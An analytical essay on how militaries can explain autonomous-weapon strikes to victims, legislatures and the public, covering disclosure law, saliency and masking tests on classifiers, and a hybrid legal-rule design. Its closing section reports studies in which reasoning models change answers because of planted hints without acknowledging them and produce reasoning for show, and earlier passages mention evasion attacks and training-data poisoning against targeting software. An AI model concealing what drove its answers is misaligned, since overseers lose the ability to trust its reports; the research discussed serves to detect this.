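The best a family can usually hope for is an inquiry, which may not give them an answer that satisfies them. In 2009 a German colonel ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. It killed many civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had been obliged to investigate the strike and that its investigation was good enough.

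The UN draft would not change this. It would require states to have effective *internal* mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, but it has no provision on informing victims. In August 2026 the ICRC asked for two more clauses, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but neither concerns what victims are told. No treaty is close, since in November the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

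### The moral case for owing reasons

With so little law on their side, victims have to rest their claim mostly on morality. In his essay "War and Massacre" (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that what we do to other people should have a justification we could offer to them in particular, and not just to the world at large. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument might run as follows:

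1. Killing people, or exposing them to a serious risk of being killed, wrongs them unless there is an adequate justification.
2. It must be possible to offer that justification to the people concerned. It is not enough that the policy does more good than harm overall.
3. A justification offered to them has to include why the force fell on them, or why they had to bear the risk.
4. With an autonomous weapon, part of the answer lies in what the weapon responded to.
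5. So whoever uses the weapon owes it to the people exposed to make sure that someone can find this out and tell them.

People who judge actions only by their consequences will reject the second premise. They will say that the weapon needs no other justification if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would have. The third premise is also open to challenge. A commander could tell the lorry driver's family that the classifier makes a small number of mistakes, that the risk was worth taking and that the driver was unlucky. That is a reason of a kind, but it explains why the commander took the risk, not why the munition hit this lorry instead of the one behind it.

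A more practical objection is that soldiers, such as an artillery crew shelling a wood, have never explained each shot to the people they fire on. If killing in war were permissible only with an explanation, hardly any army would ever have fought permissibly, and it seems odd to recognize the requirement only now that machines are involved.

The reply is that the argument requires reasons to exist and be recoverable, but doesn't require anyone to give them at the moment of firing. A rifleman who is asked afterwards why he fired might say that he saw the man raise a weapon, and a court can test that against other evidence. But nobody had such a reason for attacking this particular lorry, and the software's records may not reveal one.

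This reply only partly succeeds. Riflemen forget, lie and die, and neither the crew that fired a shell nor the soldier who laid a mine can say much about the particular person it killed. Autonomous weapons therefore look less exceptional than their critics often suggest, and the reply does not give every victim a right to a technical account. It does support a more modest duty. An armed force that replaces a rifleman with a machine should still be able to answer the questions the rifleman could have answered, and it should tell families what it finds unless it has a good reason not to.

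It is less clear what explanation enemy soldiers are owed. Shany and Shereshevsky offer a reason to doubt that "you were fighting us" is enough, as a commander might think. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom to hold back essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. An autonomous weapon uses force systematically, to the full extent that the law allows. An enemy soldier could therefore accept that the attack was lawful and still ask why nobody considered sparing him. But Shany and Shereshevsky object to the absence of that choice, so their objection would still apply to a weapon that could explain itself perfectly.

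### Other states and the public

Other governments have a narrow legal claim to information. Parties to Additional Protocol I must share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, which according to the ICRC guide includes their procedures for reviewing weapons. They do not have to share what a review found. The UN draft encourages a voluntary exchange of practices, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. Goussac and Liivoja think this exchange is still useful because military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Knowing when a rival reviews its weapons, and against what standards, gives some reassurance that it reviews them at all. That knowledge would not help a government find out why a weapon killed one of its citizens.

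National law determines what a state must tell its own public. The ICRC guide found in 2006 that at least four countries applied freedom-of-information laws to weapons reviews, with exemptions for national security, and that most American review reports were unclassified. According to Buchan, however, states often classify reviews or otherwise keep them confidential. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. The moral case for this is strong in a democracy, since the government kills in its citizens' name and with their money. But citizens do not need to know which pixels a weapon responds to in order to decide whether to support it.

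### What an enemy could do with an explanation

Some secrecy is justified. If the crew of a rocket launcher knew that the munition looked for a row of hot tubes above a truck's cab, they could cover the tubes or put heated pipes on old trucks as decoys. Buchan warns of *evasion attacks*, which alter how something looks so that the software misclassifies it, such as disguising a school bus as a military transport. An enemy might use this method to discredit the weapon's user as well as to protect its own vehicles. Marijan adds that openness about how a system works could help someone corrupt the data it learns from.

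The danger depends a good deal on what is disclosed. Knowing that the threshold is 0.90 is not much use to an enemy who has no access to the classifier. An enemy who also had a copy of the classifier could test disguises until a launcher scored 0.89. Training images and lists of known failures are also sensitive, because they show where the system is weak. It is much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning who must approve a change of threshold, whether commanders must check for civilian traffic, or how many strikes the force has found to be mistaken.

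Publishing a weapon's target profile might protect civilians better than any other disclosure, but it is also the most dangerous one. Lorry drivers would be safer if they knew what made a lorry look like a launcher to the weapon, but launcher crews could use the same information to avoid being targeted. An army that cannot publish the profile can still warn people away from the area, or choose not to use the weapon there.

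### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that secrecy and opaque software make each other worse. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes national security decisions as one black box, because classification hides them from the public and often from the people meant to oversee them. Artificial intelligence adds a second black box inside the first, because officials may not understand why their own software recommended a decision.

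Democracies ordinarily handle secret decisions by giving some people access on everyone else's behalf. In the United States these include congressional committees, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general. Deeks argues that this access achieves less when the people who have it find an unexplained output. A senator shown the munition's classified score for the lorry would still not know whether the score was reasonable. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's 2025 book, describes how oversight can fail before that stage. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had or what part it played in civilian deaths, so they may not realise there is anything to investigate.

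Deeks wants Congress to pass a general statute on high-risk uses, with reporting duties like those for covert action. The president might have to approve such uses personally, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), a report on a lecture Deeks gave that year. Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" about the government's policies and looks to allies and technology companies for help. Allies may see some of the weapons and can set conditions on their cooperation.

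Patel accepts the diagnosis but doubts some of the remedies. Reporting rules for covert action are written for separate, identifiable operations, whereas AI systems may run continuously in the background. Legislators may lack the expertise to use what they receive, public explanations could turn into boilerplate, and companies selling the software are unlikely to restrain their customer. The objection about reporting seems weaker for autonomous weapons than for decision-support systems, which Patel partly has in mind. A strike is a separate event with a time and a place, so Congress could require a report whenever an autonomous weapon hits something it should not have, though the military would first have to discover the error.

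### Disclosure in grades

An armed force can disclose different information to different groups. Reviewers with security clearance could see the classifier, the threshold, the training data and the failures. A legislative committee could receive classified reports on errors and on changes to the rules, with technical staff to interpret them. The force could publish the rules, the number of strikes and the known civilian deaths.

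Patel points to the secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance as a precedent for partial disclosure. Congress required the government to consider declassifying the court's important opinions, and the public has learned a fair amount about long-hidden programmes from the redacted versions. Patel suggests treating inventories of high-impact AI systems similarly, and supports Deeks's idea of an independent oversight board with access to classified information.

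A graded approach could serve families better than current law does. The army could tell the driver's relatives that it had launched a munition to find rocket launchers, that the software mistook his lorry for one, whether anyone had checked the road for traffic, and what the inquiry concluded. None of that reveals the target profile. If the inquiry found which feature of the lorry misled the software, the army would have some reason to withhold that detail while the software remained in service, and less after replacing it.

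The weak point is that outsiders have to trust the people inside. The ICRC guide found that three of the countries that had disclosed their arrangements drew their permanent reviewers from the defence ministry, while Sweden included a foreign ministry lawyer. A reviewer who answers to the officials buying the weapon may not press very hard for an explanation.

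## Which inputs the system responded to

An investigator with full clearance could go through the munition's whole file on the lorry without finding out why the lorry scored 0.93. The file contains the infrared video, the images used to train the classifier, the target profile and the boundaries of the search area. All of these contributed to the strike in some sense, and engineers might call any of them an input.

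### Four things called inputs

The most obvious inputs are the sensors' recordings, which can mislead even when the equipment works. In *Combat Code Compliance*, a thesis on the law governing AI in targeting, Afina (2024) gives the example of Soviet early-warning satellites that signalled an American missile attack in 1983 because sunlight was reflecting off clouds. Often the recordings are also poor. In *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari (2026) describes a model for sonar images that failed for this reason.

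The training images were an indirect input: the munition did not carry them, but they shaped its classifier's parameters. People also supplied information before launch, including the target profile, the map limits and intelligence about where the enemy unit was operating.

Finally, some of the inputs changed the output, which means the munition would have done something else if any one of them had been different. A single video frame may contain 300,000 pixels, and most of them could have been different without affecting the result.

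An account of the strike needs this last kind. The other three establish only what the software had to work with. The profile and the training images would have been the same if the munition had hit a real launcher, so they cannot by themselves explain why it hit a lorry. They become useful once the investigator knows what the system responded to. If the drainage pipes raised the score, for example, the training images may help explain why.

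Some influential inputs are easy to identify from the system's written rules. If the munition attacks only inside a mapped area, the lorry's position affected the choice. The image's influence is harder to identify because the classifier contains no written rule about images.

The answer also depends on what the lorry is compared with. Its warm engine explains why the system chose it over an empty stretch of road. The lorry behind also had a warm engine, so the pipes may explain why the system chose the first lorry over that one. Both answers can be true, but the driver's family would probably be asking about the second comparison. An account should specify which comparison it is making.

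### How well the proxy tracks the legal fact

Knowing that the classifier responded to a launcher-like outline would not explain why the outline was a reason to attack. A launcher is a lawful target because it contributes to the enemy's military action, and the outline is only a proxy for that contribution.

For the outline to indicate a lawful target, it has to indicate a launcher, and being a launcher has to make the object a lawful target. The second inference is strong, since launchers are military objectives by nature. The first is weaker, and its strength varies from place to place. Suppose the outline in the profile fits 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of lorries. If three launchers and ten lorries are in the search area, nearly every object that fits will be a launcher. Around a busy road, with three launchers and 300 lorries, the outline will fit about three of each, so an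 object that fits is about as likely to be a lorry as a launcher. An account should therefore include how well the outline worked where the commander used it, as well as in testing.

Both links can be weak when the targets are people. Afina describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme that used location and messaging logs from mobile phones to infer who might be a courier for Al-Qaeda. Phone records do not establish that someone is a courier, and even if the inference were correct, the law might not permit an attack on that person.

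Afina nevertheless argues that using proxies is not unlawful in itself. Direct evidence is scarce in war, and even a uniform does not prove that someone may be attacked, because a soldier who is surrendering is protected. Afina instead asks whether the system performs lawfully with the proxies it has. This seems right, but it makes the lawfulness of the whole arrangement depend on how strongly each proxy is linked to what it stands for.

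People misjudge proxies too. In 1991 the United States bombed the Al-Amiriyyah air-raid shelter in Baghdad, believing it was a military command centre. According to Afina, the evidence included fences, intercepted communications and aerial images of military vehicles. But a nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque stood nearby, and signs in Arabic and English marked the building as a shelter. Afina argues that the neighbouring buildings should have served as proxies for civilian use. An account of a mistaken strike should therefore include any contrary evidence that was available but did not affect the decision.

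With learned classifiers, it may be hard to guess which civilian objects are at risk. The campaign group Article 36 points out that the features behind a false match may not seem significant to a person. A commander could look at every vehicle on the road and not realise that the system might mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a target.

### What the system could not sense

Some facts that matter in law never become inputs. If a launcher's crew have abandoned it and are walking away with their hands up, a camera may record only a launcher and some warm shapes. If a crew member is lying wounded inside, it may record only the launcher. If the army has given an old military truck to a farmers' cooperative, the truck will look the same as it did before.

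Better technology could help more in some of these cases than in others. Surrender normally involves a visible act, such as raising one's hands or throwing down a weapon. Afina suggests that software could be trained to recognise such acts, but the training data would have to include local gestures and expressions as well as white flags. Wounds are often not visible from the air. A change of use may leave no physical trace, in which case the munition would have that information only if someone supplied it.

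Designers could add conditions for holding fire, for example by programming the weapon to attack vehicles with a certain heat-shape unless they carry a medical emblem. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because it would protect only those displaying a sign the sensor can read. This is a good objection to using such a feature to justify an otherwise careless launch, but a much weaker one to adding it to a weapon that a commander could already use lawfully.

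Analysing the image will not reveal which inputs were missing. The account therefore has to list the facts that would have made the attack unlawful and check whether the system could detect each one. For the lorry, that list would include the driver's civilian status, which the munition could detect only from the vehicle's appearance.

### Finding what mattered in an image

Researchers can find out which parts of an image influenced a classifier in several ways. The quickest is a *heat map*, also called a saliency map, which colours the image according to how much each part mattered. In the simplest version, the computer works out how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If *S* is the score and *x* is the brightness of one pixel, this is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*. Pixels with large gradients get strong colours.

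A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but the investigator wants to know what would have happened without the pipes. *Masking* comes closer to answering that:

1. Run the stored image through the same version of the software and confirm that the score is 0.93.
2. Cover one part of the image, for instance with a grey patch, and run it again.
3. Restore that part, cover the next one, and continue until every part has had its turn.
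4. Compare the scores. If covering the pipes brings the score down to 0.48 and covering the cab only brings it down to 0.91, the pipes mattered much more.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, demonstrates a version of this with random masks. The paper describes a hypothetical submarine officer whose software cannot determine whether a boat is civilian or military. The authors ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling boat. It gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treat as civilian, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". The heat map for the military category highlighted the bow but only marked a region, so it took a person to recognise the harpoon there. The heat map was useful in this case, but the authors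 chose the photograph as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often heat maps help.

Masking part of an image can produce a picture unlike anything in the training images. If a grey rectangle covers a lorry's load of pipes, the score may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the pipes are missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results of tests based on altering an image depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them and which category's score the researchers measure. Two competent investigators could therefore mask the same image and rank the importance of its parts differently.

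Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, replaced parts of ships in photographs with parts of other ships instead of blank patches. They studied a classifier that sorted photographs of ships into 26 types with 77.6 per cent accuracy. They divided each ship into six parts, the front, middle and rear of the hull and of the superstructure, which gave 2⁶ = 64 combinations of parts to keep or replace. They tried every combination with parts from ships of other types and recorded when the classifier stopped giving the right answer. Because the joins might confuse the classifier, they also swapped in parts from ships of the same type and subtracted that effect.

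About 46 per cent of the remaining sensitivity was to the hull, although a ship's type depends mostly on what stands on top of it. This does not prove that the classifier was working badly, because hulls may carry some information about type and the classifier tended to follow the superstructure when the two conflicted. Mohammad and Younis also leave open whether its reliance on the hull was a fault.

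The same swaps can also show the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Mohammad and Younis look for the fewest parts whose replacement changes the classifier's output. For the lorry, the equivalent would be the smallest realistic change that brings the score below 0.90. This is probably the most useful finding for a family or a commander, because it can be stated as "with a load of timber, the munition would have flown on". There may be several such changes, though, and the researchers can find only those they think to try.

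### Testing the heat maps

A heat map can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this with two tests. The first replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the classifiers had learned, so a heat map that reflected this learning should have changed a great deal. The second compared heat maps from classifiers trained on images with shuffled labels with those from correctly trained ones.

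Plain gradient maps and a popular method called Grad-CAM passed both tests. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed, and their maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the classifier. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without learning anything. An investigator using one of these methods might see the lorry's pipes and cab outlined and conclude that the classifier had responded to them, even though a scrambled classifier would have produced nearly the same picture.

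Weapons often use object detectors, which locate and classify objects in a scene. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the scrambling test on three detectors with four heat-map methods and scored the results on their own scale. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, two scored 5 and two scored 1. The exact numbers matter little, because they rest on the researchers' visual judgements of only 15 detections. But the scores suggest that an armed force cannot rely on a method's good results with other detectors and has to test it on the one in the weapon.

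The scrambling test has critics too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work showing that heat maps can remain deceptively similar because some of the image's structure survives the scrambling. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a redesigned test that some of the failing methods pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass and still be uninformative in practice. It seems reasonable to treat a failure as a serious warning and a pass as a minimum requirement.

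A better check is to build a known cue into the images and test whether the method detects reliance on it. Mohammad and Younis grafted particular hulls onto ships so that, in training, the hull matched the correct label 90 per cent of the time. They then trained classifiers in five ways, some of which discouraged reliance on the hull. Across 45 trained versions, the more often swapping the hull changed a classifier's answer, the worse that classifier did on ships whose hulls matched the wrong label (correlation −0.94). This is good evidence that swapping can detect reliance on a part, though real images are messier and nobody knows in advance which parts a classifier relies on.

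### When the classifier learns the background

Radar researchers have documented something similar to a popular story, probably a legend, about an army that trained a computer to spot tanks in photographs. In the story, the computer did very well, but all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather.

Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from radar echoes, and it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR, a standard public collection of these images, covers ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks identify about 99 per cent of them correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these borders still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles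 correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in more varied places, a network that was never shown a vehicle scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

Those results prove that the ground contains clues to the right answer, but not that a network uses them when the vehicle is also visible, because Shaya trained separate networks on the blanked images. Testing in new scenes provides better evidence. Shaya trained one network on whole images from two simple landscapes, where it identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles. In factory, urban and woodland scenes, it identified only 22.8 per cent. A second network, trained on the vehicles alone, identified 30.8 per cent in the same new scenes. The background had apparently misled the first network. But 30.8 per cent is still very poor, so the background explains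 only part of the drop.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that, for four of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, the part of the image that showed the vehicle counted against the right answer. An investigator who saw only that the network had named the vehicle correctly would have no reason to suspect this.

Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 of them. It matched the first network's accuracy on whole images but was four to six percentage points more accurate at identifying vehicles from the background alone. Ordinary accuracy figures would not show this difference, so Shaya recommends also publishing results for the background alone and the vehicle alone.

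The viewing angle can also become a false clue. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles from two angles, but left some vehicle types out of the images from the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those missing types at the second angle as vehicles it had seen from that angle in training. Random guessing would have produced about 75 per cent. This matters for a loitering munition because it may see a lorry from an angle at which its training images showed mostly launchers.

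Patterns like these are hard to spot in one image at a time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. Reviewers would have to inspect large numbers of heat maps by hand to work out why it succeeded or failed. The researchers instead had software group images by their surroundings and describe each group in a few words, so that a reviewer could see where errors were concentrated. The descriptions of the military images overlapped too much for the process to run without people. The groupings can also show only that errors are more common with, say, snow. Someone would still have to alter the snow in the images and rerun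 the model to learn whether it caused the errors.

### Decoys

A decoy can fool a classifier even when the classifier responds to the features its designers intended. If the enemy mounts heated tubes on an old truck, masking the tubes will lower the classifier's score, just as it would for a real launcher. The test correctly shows that the system responded to the tubes, but it cannot show that they were fake.

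Afina thinks that using several proxies together makes a system harder to fool, and may even be a legal precaution. If somebody altered a hospital's emblem, a system that relied on the emblem alone might miss the hospital, while one that also considered emergency vehicle traffic might not. Afina accepts that an enemy can exploit proxies too, for instance by surrounding a command centre with playgrounds. More proxies help only if they are hard to fake together, and a moving truck with heated tubes can fake outline, heat and movement at once.

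The scores of a decoy and the lorry could therefore have the same explanation. The decoy differs in that somebody built it to be mistaken for a launcher, which the investigator will have to establish from intelligence or the wreckage.

### Investigating the lorry

The investigator can now rerun the stored frames to check that they score 0.93 again. If they do not, the recording or the software version is wrong, and any further analysis would be about a different system.

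An engineer could next replace the pipes with loads from other infrared images, then put the pipes back and replace the road. Swapping parts between similar lorries would measure the effect of the joins. Suppose that replacing the pipes brings the score below 0.90 in 46 of 50 trials, and replacing the road does so in three. Then the pipes very probably made the difference. The sun may have warmed them until they looked like launch tubes, which the engineer could test by making them cooler in the image while keeping their shape.

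If the road turned out to matter more, investigators would next examine the training images and ask who had accepted a collection in which launchers nearly always stood on country roads. If both the road and the pipes mattered, then a load of pipes on that kind of road was enough for the system to choose the target, but either one alone might not have been.

The work would be harder if the munition had combined an infrared sensor with an ordinary colour camera, because the investigator would also need to know which sensor had influenced the target choice more. Methods for this are at an early stage in defence research. *From transparency to trust* (2026) outlines plans to develop one in a doctoral project.

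Even a clear result about the pipes would apply only to this lorry. Before launching another munition, the commander would need to know what else on the road the classifier would respond to in the same way. Scaffolding poles and gas cylinders would be worth testing first.

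## How the system got from inputs to a target

Suppose the engineer's tests show that the sun-warmed pipes pushed the lorry's score above 0.90. The driver's family might still ask what the software's reasoning was. They could be asking what produced the score, whether there was a good reason to attack, or how the army describes the strike afterwards.

### Cause, justification and afterthought

A causal explanation describes the process that led to the output. The camera recorded a row of long, warm shapes, the classifier computed a score of 0.93 from them, and the munition dived because the score was above the threshold of 0.90.

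A justification gives reasons for thinking that an attack was right or lawful. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes justification from explanation, since a justification addresses why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made.

A *faithful* explanation states what caused the system's output. An afterthought is a plausible explanation that a person or software composes later. For example, the army's reporting software might write that the vehicle was as long as a launcher and was driving away from a suspected firing point. Both statements could be true, but if the classifier received no data about movement, the second had nothing to do with the strike.

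The warm pipes correctly explain the lorry strike, but they do not justify it, because they do not make a vehicle a lawful target. A strike can also have a sound justification that does not explain it. If the next munition hits a real launcher, a military lawyer can easily justify the attack, yet the classifier may have responded mainly to the country road, much as Shaya's radar networks apparently relied on the ground around a vehicle. If so, the system might also attack a milk tanker on that road.

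Even the lorry strike might have a justification, since a reasonable mistake can be lawful. That would justify the launch without explaining the score.

Explanations produced after the fact are a problem because they can be convincing even when they are wrong. Miller's review points out that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more persuasive explanation may work better than the true cause. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes defence-funded experiments in which people trusted an AI planner more, and allocated resources better, when it came with explanations. Those explanations were probably useful, but false ones might have raised trust too. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, therefore want explanations to be accurate as well as persuasive.

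### Written rules

How much anyone can learn about why a system chose a target depends on how engineers built its software. Kwik and Van Engers see it as a major advantage of written rules that designers set them deliberately, which makes it clear why the program reached its result.

For example, the munition might be programmed to attack any vehicle in the search area that is nine to twelve metres long and carries at least four parallel tubes hotter than 40°C. The log for the lorry might record a length of 10.4 metres and six tubes at 46°C. Together, the rule and the log would faithfully explain the final step. They would also make the fault obvious, since a load of pipes fits the description, and a reviewer might have noticed this before launch.

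But the system still has to find six tubes in an infrared image, and rules for that are very hard to write. Kwik and Van Engers compare such tasks to riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice because nobody can fully explain how to do it. Designers turn to machine learning for the same reason. Kwik and Van Engers also warn that a system can be opaque as a whole even if people can interpret each of its models.

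### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier has no rules to read, so engineers have to approximate what it does or examine it from inside. Heat maps and masking show which parts of one image mattered. Engineers can also alter the image many times, record the classifier's scores and fit a simple formula to them. The formula might give the pipes a large weight and the road a small one. People can read this formula, but the classifier does not use it, and it approximates the classifier's scores only for images similar to this one.

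Looking inside a network means studying its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it produces between input and output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools for doing this on language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The researchers first collected surprising outputs and edited the prompts to see which changes affected them. In one case, a model misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 responses.

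The researchers then had another AI model predict which edits would change the output, with and without the tools. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6 per cent of the relevant cases included a statement that the part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. A similar report on the lorry would list "tubes" and "launcher" without establishing that the tubes had led to the label.

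The result may not carry over to image classifiers, and the tools were allowed to read activations but not change them. For now, though, altering the input and rerunning the software seems the more dependable way to find a cause.

### A hybrid with explicit legal tests

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hypothetical system in which learned components would recognise objects and predict what an attack would do, and written rules would then apply the law to the results. They do not claim that anyone could build it today. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) describe the system in more detail in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*.

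The system follows the military targeting cycle. It compares possible attacks, each combining a target with a weapon, its ammunition and a delivery method.

| Stage | What the software does | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Stores the minimum results an attack must achieve | The commander sets the minimums |
| Options | Lists the attacks available in the circumstances | Intelligence about the area and the enemy |
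| Distinction | Removes attacks aimed at civilians or anything else the law protects | Design and testing of the recognition software |
| Prediction | Estimates the probability of each possible result | Design and testing of the prediction software |
| Valuation | Rates each result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians | Formulas, or examples that people have already rated |
| Legal tests | Rejects attacks that fail any test | The limit on civilian harm and a list of treaty restrictions |
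| Ranking | Puts the remaining attacks in order of military advantage | The decision to let the system rank them at all |

Before the legal tests, the software works out averages weighted by probability. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of harming no civilians and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm rated at 10, its expected harm is 2. Writing *IH* for expected incidental harm and *MA* for expected military advantage, the three main tests in the first paper are:

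- **Choice of target**, from Article 57(3): if two attacks offer a similar *MA*, prefer the one with the lower *IH*.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is lawful only if *IH*/*MA* is no greater than a limit, *p*.
- **Minimising harm:** choose the option with the lowest *IH*/*MA*.

An attack with an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 8 has a ratio of 0.25, so it is proportionate if *p* is 0.5. The system also checks each attack against weapons treaties and the commander's goals. If no attack passes every check, the system does not attack.

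Kwik and colleagues would check the learned components statistically, by measuring how often they are right, and the legal tests by formal and legal analysis. An error in the 2023 paper shows why readable tests are valuable. Its proportionality formula replaces harm with a number for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises. As printed, an attack passes if its military advantage is *no more* than *p* times civilian welfare. If *p* is 2 and welfare is 5, an attack with an advantage of 8 passes, but one with an advantage of 12 and the same effect on civilians fails. This result is backwards, because in law a greater advantage can justify more harm. It is presumably a slip, since the earlier formula works properly. A reader can find it by hand, but the same error inside a neural network might go unnoticed for years.

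The hybrid would probably not have saved the lorry driver. Once the recognition software had labelled the lorry a launcher, the system would have rated the military advantage of the attack as high and counted the driver as an enemy soldier. The attack could then have passed every legal test. The log would help investigators trace the failure to the recognition stage, but they would still have to work out why the software mislabelled the lorry.

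Zurek and colleagues assume that the distinction stage works, though they acknowledge that it would need sophisticated recognition software. They expect that it will soon be feasible to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but consider it much harder to identify civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experiment that verified a formal model for checking a device's compliance. But Zurek and colleagues think the main difficulty with the legal tests is assigning numbers to advantage and harm, not the reasoning that follows.

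That difficulty also limits how much the hybrid can explain. Reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians in it. The system needs a number for each, which may come from a formula or from a model trained on human ratings. If it comes from a model, part of the supposedly explicit legal test depends on another learned model, and an investigator could see that the system scored the museum 7 without learning why. The law does not set a value for *p* either, so somebody has to choose one.

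People also decide which tests to delegate. For example, a commander could leave a drone only the task of minimising harm and make every other assessment personally. Zurek and colleagues say that the commander remains responsible for the attack whatever the system does, but they leave open whether people exercise human control by labelling training data.

### Why this object and not that one

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers call the actual event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* gives a difference that accounts for the fact rather than the foil. Miller's review uses the example of software that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. The six legs are enough to explain why the software labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider. A full explanation would also have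 to cover the eyes, the wings and the lack of a stinger.

"Why did the munition attack this lorry and not the one behind it?" is a contrastive question in this sense. So is "Why did the software label it a launcher rather than a lorry?", and the answer might be the tube-like shapes. The foil can also be the same object at another time. If the lorry scored 0.61 and then 0.93 ten seconds later, the explanation might be that the road had curved, so the camera could now see the load from the side.

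*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests contrastive explanations as an alternative to approximating a model with a simpler formula, partly because they are easier to produce than an account of the whole model. It also reports an objection from the philosopher Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories of explanation can already handle contrasts. An investigator can still use the method even if Ruben is right. But whoever picks the comparison can steer the answer. An army could compare the lorry only with an empty road and never have to mention the pipes. The people asking should therefore choose the comparison, which requires records detailed enough to support more than one.

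This matters most when a weapon ranks several candidates. Imagine a munition finds two real launchers. One is beside a farmhouse and scores 0.97, and the other is in an empty field and scores 0.95. The munition attacks the one beside the farmhouse. Both passed the threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the choice. If the software ranked them by score, it chose the launcher beside the farmhouse because 0.97 is higher than 0.95. That reason is irrelevant to Article 57(3), which would have favoured the launcher in the field if both offered a similar military advantage.

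To find this out, an investigator needs data on the launcher that the munition did not attack. If the weapon stored only the image and score of its final target, the investigator could not answer the question. The hybrid handles this case better, because it estimates advantage and harm for every option and could log the comparison. Someone would still have to specify how close two estimates must be to count as "similar".

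### Explanations in words

The lorry's classifier outputs only a score, but language models can explain their answers in writing, and many also produce reasoning text before they answer. Researchers have studied whether this text reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Their work applies to weapons only where a language model is part of the targeting chain, for instance if an army uses one to summarise intelligence, recommend targets or write reports on strikes.

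A common test of a model's stated reasoning is to plant a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for the claim that the model had given the same answer before.

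Earlier research had found much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the difference may be because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on the method of judging, and a second method put Young's overall rate at 82.6 per cent. Even so, the models often failed to mention something that had changed their answers.

The models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. If a note in a target folder had influenced a model to recommend a strike, an officer who read only the recommendation might never find out.

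Mentioning a hint is also a fairly low standard. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models that settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning for show.

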